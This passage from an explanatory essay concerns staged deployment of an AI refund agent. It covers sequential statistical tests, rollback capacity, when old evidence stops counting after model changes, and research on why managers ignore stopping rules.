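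A sequential test avoids this by allowing for repeated looks from the start. The simplest kind, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two failure rates. The refund company could choose 1 in 20,000 as acceptable, since the agent would then cost $2.10 per refund, and 1 in 5,000 as unacceptable, since it would then cost $5.10. A serious failure is four times as likely at the unacceptable rate, while a clean case is very slightly less likely. The company multiplies these ratios together as cases come in to see which rate fits the results better. It goes back if the unacceptable rate becomes 20 times as good a fit as the acceptable one, and expands if the reverse happens.

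Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running score:

1. Add 1 point for every case without a serious failure.
2. Subtract about 9,200 points for every serious failure.
3. Expand if the score reaches 20,000, and go back if it reaches −20,000.
4. Otherwise, stay at the present size.

If the true rate is acceptable, the chance of wrongly going back is at most 5%, even if somebody checks the score after every case. If the rate is unacceptable, the chance of wrongly expanding is also at most 5%. A pilot with no failures scores 3,000, so the company would need another 17,000 cases without a failure before expanding. It would go back if three failures occurred within the first 7,700 cases. The company uses the score to decide whether to expand and the stage-size rule to decide how far.

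Uber has used a more elaborate version for new features in its apps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example in which a feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users on five successive days. Software continuously tests whether the feature has worsened measures such as app crashes.

The test gave too many false alarms when it treated every observation as independent, because one person may use the app many times. Zhao and colleagues solved this by randomly dividing users into ten groups and measuring how much the results changed when they left out each group in turn. False alarms then stayed below 5%, even with hourly checks for a week. The refund company would have a similar problem if one fraud ring caused several failures. It could count them as a single failure, but only if it had written that rule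 down beforehand. Otherwise managers could explain away almost any bad week by finding something the failures had in common.

### What to decide before a stage begins

The company has to decide what counts as a serious failure before it sees any results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting separate criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, and documenting the critical failures to look for. It also advises keeping a full record of the agent's actions for at least the duration of the rollout. The refund company should keep its records longer, since some fraud in the final stage will surface only after the rollout ends.

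The records should show what kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a driverless car should brake or take other evasive action. The software can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. The paper found that records which only count failures, without distinguishing between these types, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A refund log that records only "wrong decision" has the same defect, because refusing a valid claim and paying a fraudulent one have very different consequences.

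They also point out that if a car brakes and there is no crash, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Similarly, when a reviewer stops a payment, the company has to find out whether the customer was honest before it can tell whether the agent or the reviewer was wrong.

#### How long a stage should last

A stage should last longer than the usual delay in detecting harm, and a case should count as clean only once that delay has passed. If fraud typically takes eight weeks to surface, the company could run the 30,000 cases over eight weeks and then wait another eight before deciding. If 10% of fraud still takes longer to appear, the bound on all 33,000 clean cases rises from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 9,900.

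The agent should not carry on at the same pace during the wait. It would handle another 30,000 cases before anyone knew whether the first 30,000 were sound, which would double the possible damage. The company could hand the work back to staff for those eight weeks. Doing so would cost money, but it would also test whether the company can manage without the agent.

#### A way back that works

If a refund takes six minutes by hand, the company would need about nine full-time staff to process this stage's 3,750 weekly cases manually. It should keep at least that many until the stage has passed its gate. At full volume the company would need about 48, and keeping them all on standby would cost more than the agent saves. By then it should at least know how many people it could bring back within a month and which refunds could safely wait.

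Switching off an agent does not undo what it has already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes restoring the old version if a changed agent fails a limited trial, but warns that some effects on the outside world cannot be undone. Agents with powerful tools therefore also need transaction controls and procedures for correcting errors. For example, the refund company could hold payments to newly changed bank accounts for three days so that it can still cancel them.

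### When evidence expires

A clean record belongs to a particular agent in particular conditions, and a company should decide beforehand which changes will make it start counting again:

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | Nearly all of it, since any decision could now be different |
| New instructions | Cases that the new wording might affect, which can be hard to identify |
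| New tool or permission | Any evidence about failures that require the new access |
| Lighter review | The count of failures that reached customers, but not the record of what the agent drafted |

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues that companies too often either reuse all of their old evidence or throw it all away. Its example is a driverless car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and now has to drive in spring and summer. If an assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 earlier failure-free scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

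The one-eighth rate is not fixed, because in the example the value of old evidence levels off. No amount of winter driving can remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The method also covers only changes in conditions, not in software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work, so a company that changes its agent's model has no comparable basis for claiming the same credit.

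An organisation can recover some evidence with little work by running old requests through the new version in a replica system. If the two versions make different decisions on 500 of 33,000 requests, people can check those 500. This won't reveal new problems with kinds of request missing from the old records, or in conversations that go differently because the new agent asks different questions.

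*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a similar practice in a large customer-support system. The system's developers run their full set of tests before switching to any new model, and they start new versions of the agent on 1% to 5% of traffic. At 5% of the refund company's planned volume, a new version would handle 3,000 cases in about three weeks, compared with eight weeks for the original pilot.

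### Whether managers obey stopping rules

Experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that a stopping rule works better when the person who must follow it did not write it. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies on senior executives deciding whether to continue with a failing new product. Neither better information nor a stopping rule the executives set themselves at launch helped much. The two most effective remedies were committing the executives to a rule already set and bringing in somebody new to make the decision. A new decision maker worked marginally better, but no remedy entirely removed the bias towards continuing.

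Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) report in *Stuck in the Past* that some executives who had set their own rule ignored it. Their own experiment suggests why a new decision maker may not be enough. Of 130 participants, 52% stayed with a losing product, mainly because a favourable first impression affected how they interpreted later bad news. People who had not been in charge of the launch but had formed a good opinion of the product behaved much like those who had been in charge. A director who has read a glowing report on the refund pilot may therefore be little better than its sponsor at judging the agent. The company would do better to choose somebody who had no part in the pilot and has not yet formed a view of the agent.

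Simonson and Staw tested six remedies in an earlier set of experiments in 1992, which Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. Three reduced spending after bad news: having people set minimum targets, easing their worries about having to justify themselves, and judging them on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Listing the pros and cons of each option did not help.

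The success of minimum targets is hard to reconcile with the finding that executives' own stopping rules did little. Later researchers also failed to reproduce the benefit of judging people on how they decide, even with a stronger treatment and a larger sample. In their own test, Pala and colleagues gave students bad news about a supermarket's strategy. Students who also got a diagram of how the business worked then invested less than those who got no help, but a plain list of factors to monitor worked about as well.

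Stopping rules can also backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, asked business students whether to continue with a car part that had won 23.75% of its market. Some had been told to continue only if the share was at least 25%. Of those, 72.6% continued, compared with 50.8% of students who had no rule. Among students who had not launched the product, 68.8% continued with the rule and 35.5% without it. Because the product had only just missed the minimum, students given the rule seem to have seen 25% as a target within reach and paid less attention to how far the product was from its original goals.

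In a second experiment, the minimum was 10% and the result was 9.5%, and 60% of the students with a stopping rule still continued. The participants were students and the company was imaginary, and Liang did not test results that missed the minimum by a wide margin. He still recommends stopping rules, but a written minimum is clearly not enough on its own. He also cites an earlier study in which no product team reported using a stopping rule.

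The refund company could have the payment system enforce its rule. When the score reaches −20,000, the agent would lose its permission to pay and could only draft refunds for staff. This automatic stop is weak if the sponsor can easily reverse it. Feldman and Wong found that people were more willing to continue a failing project when continuing required action, so someone other than the sponsor should have the power to restore the permission.

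The case for changing the decision maker is not settled either. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) questions whether the change is necessary for "real options", where a first investment gives a company the choice of whether to go further. A staged rollout fits that description. A company can still use both a pre-set rule and an independent decision maker, because they cost little compared with a failed expansion.

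### What waiting costs

If the agent is good, expanding in slow stages delays its benefits. Suppose the refund company has finished its pilot and can either expand fully at once or spend 16 weeks on the 30,000-case stage. At full volume, the agent would handle about 308,000 refunds in those 16 weeks, about 278,000 more than in the slower stage.

For simplicity, suppose the true rate of serious failure is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 4,000. At the lower rate, the agent saves $1.70 per refund, and waiting costs the company about $470,000. At the higher rate, the agent loses $3.10 per refund, and waiting avoids about $860,000 in losses plus the $500,000 cost of rehiring staff, or about $1.36 million in total. Waiting is worthwhile on average if there is more than about a 26% chance that the higher rate is the true one.

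A company that considered the two rates equally likely before the pilot should put the chance of the bad one at 33% after a clean result. It would then gain about $130,000 on average by waiting. If it had put that chance at only 10% before the pilot, perhaps because many similar companies already used the agent safely, it would lose about $380,000 on average by waiting.

These results assume that a company that expanded immediately would take 16 weeks to discover a bad agent and reverse course. If it took less time, waiting would be worth less. The calculation also assumes that the company can tell the two rates apart from the results of the stage. It nearly always could, because in 30,000 cases a bad agent would cause 7.5 serious failures on average and a good one 0.3.

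Averages are a poor guide for a company that could not survive the worse outcome. A bad agent at full volume would cause about 77 serious failures in 16 weeks, far more than the 30 the company can bear. The company might sensibly accept the losses from waiting even when expanding sooner is better on average.

The case for waiting weakens quickly as evidence accumulates. After a clean second stage, the chance that the agent has the bad rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the loss from delaying expansion for another small stage would far outweigh the value of that stage. A company that insisted on ten equally cautious gates would waste most of the agent's benefit.

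A company can keep the approved version running while it tests a new model on a small share of cases. This answers a related objection, that developers release new models faster than a company can complete its gates. If each stage takes 16 weeks and a new model arrives every 12, a company that always switches will never finish. A company that keeps the approved version during testing loses only the extra savings the new model would have brought. If the new model would save another 5 cents per refund, keeping it from 278,000 refunds costs about $14,000.

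A company cannot go back to an old model once the vendor withdraws it, so it should find out how long each version will remain available before building a rollout around one. When an update contains an urgent security fix, keeping the old version may be more dangerous than switching. The company can then install the fix at once and reduce the agent's permissions until the new version has its own track record.
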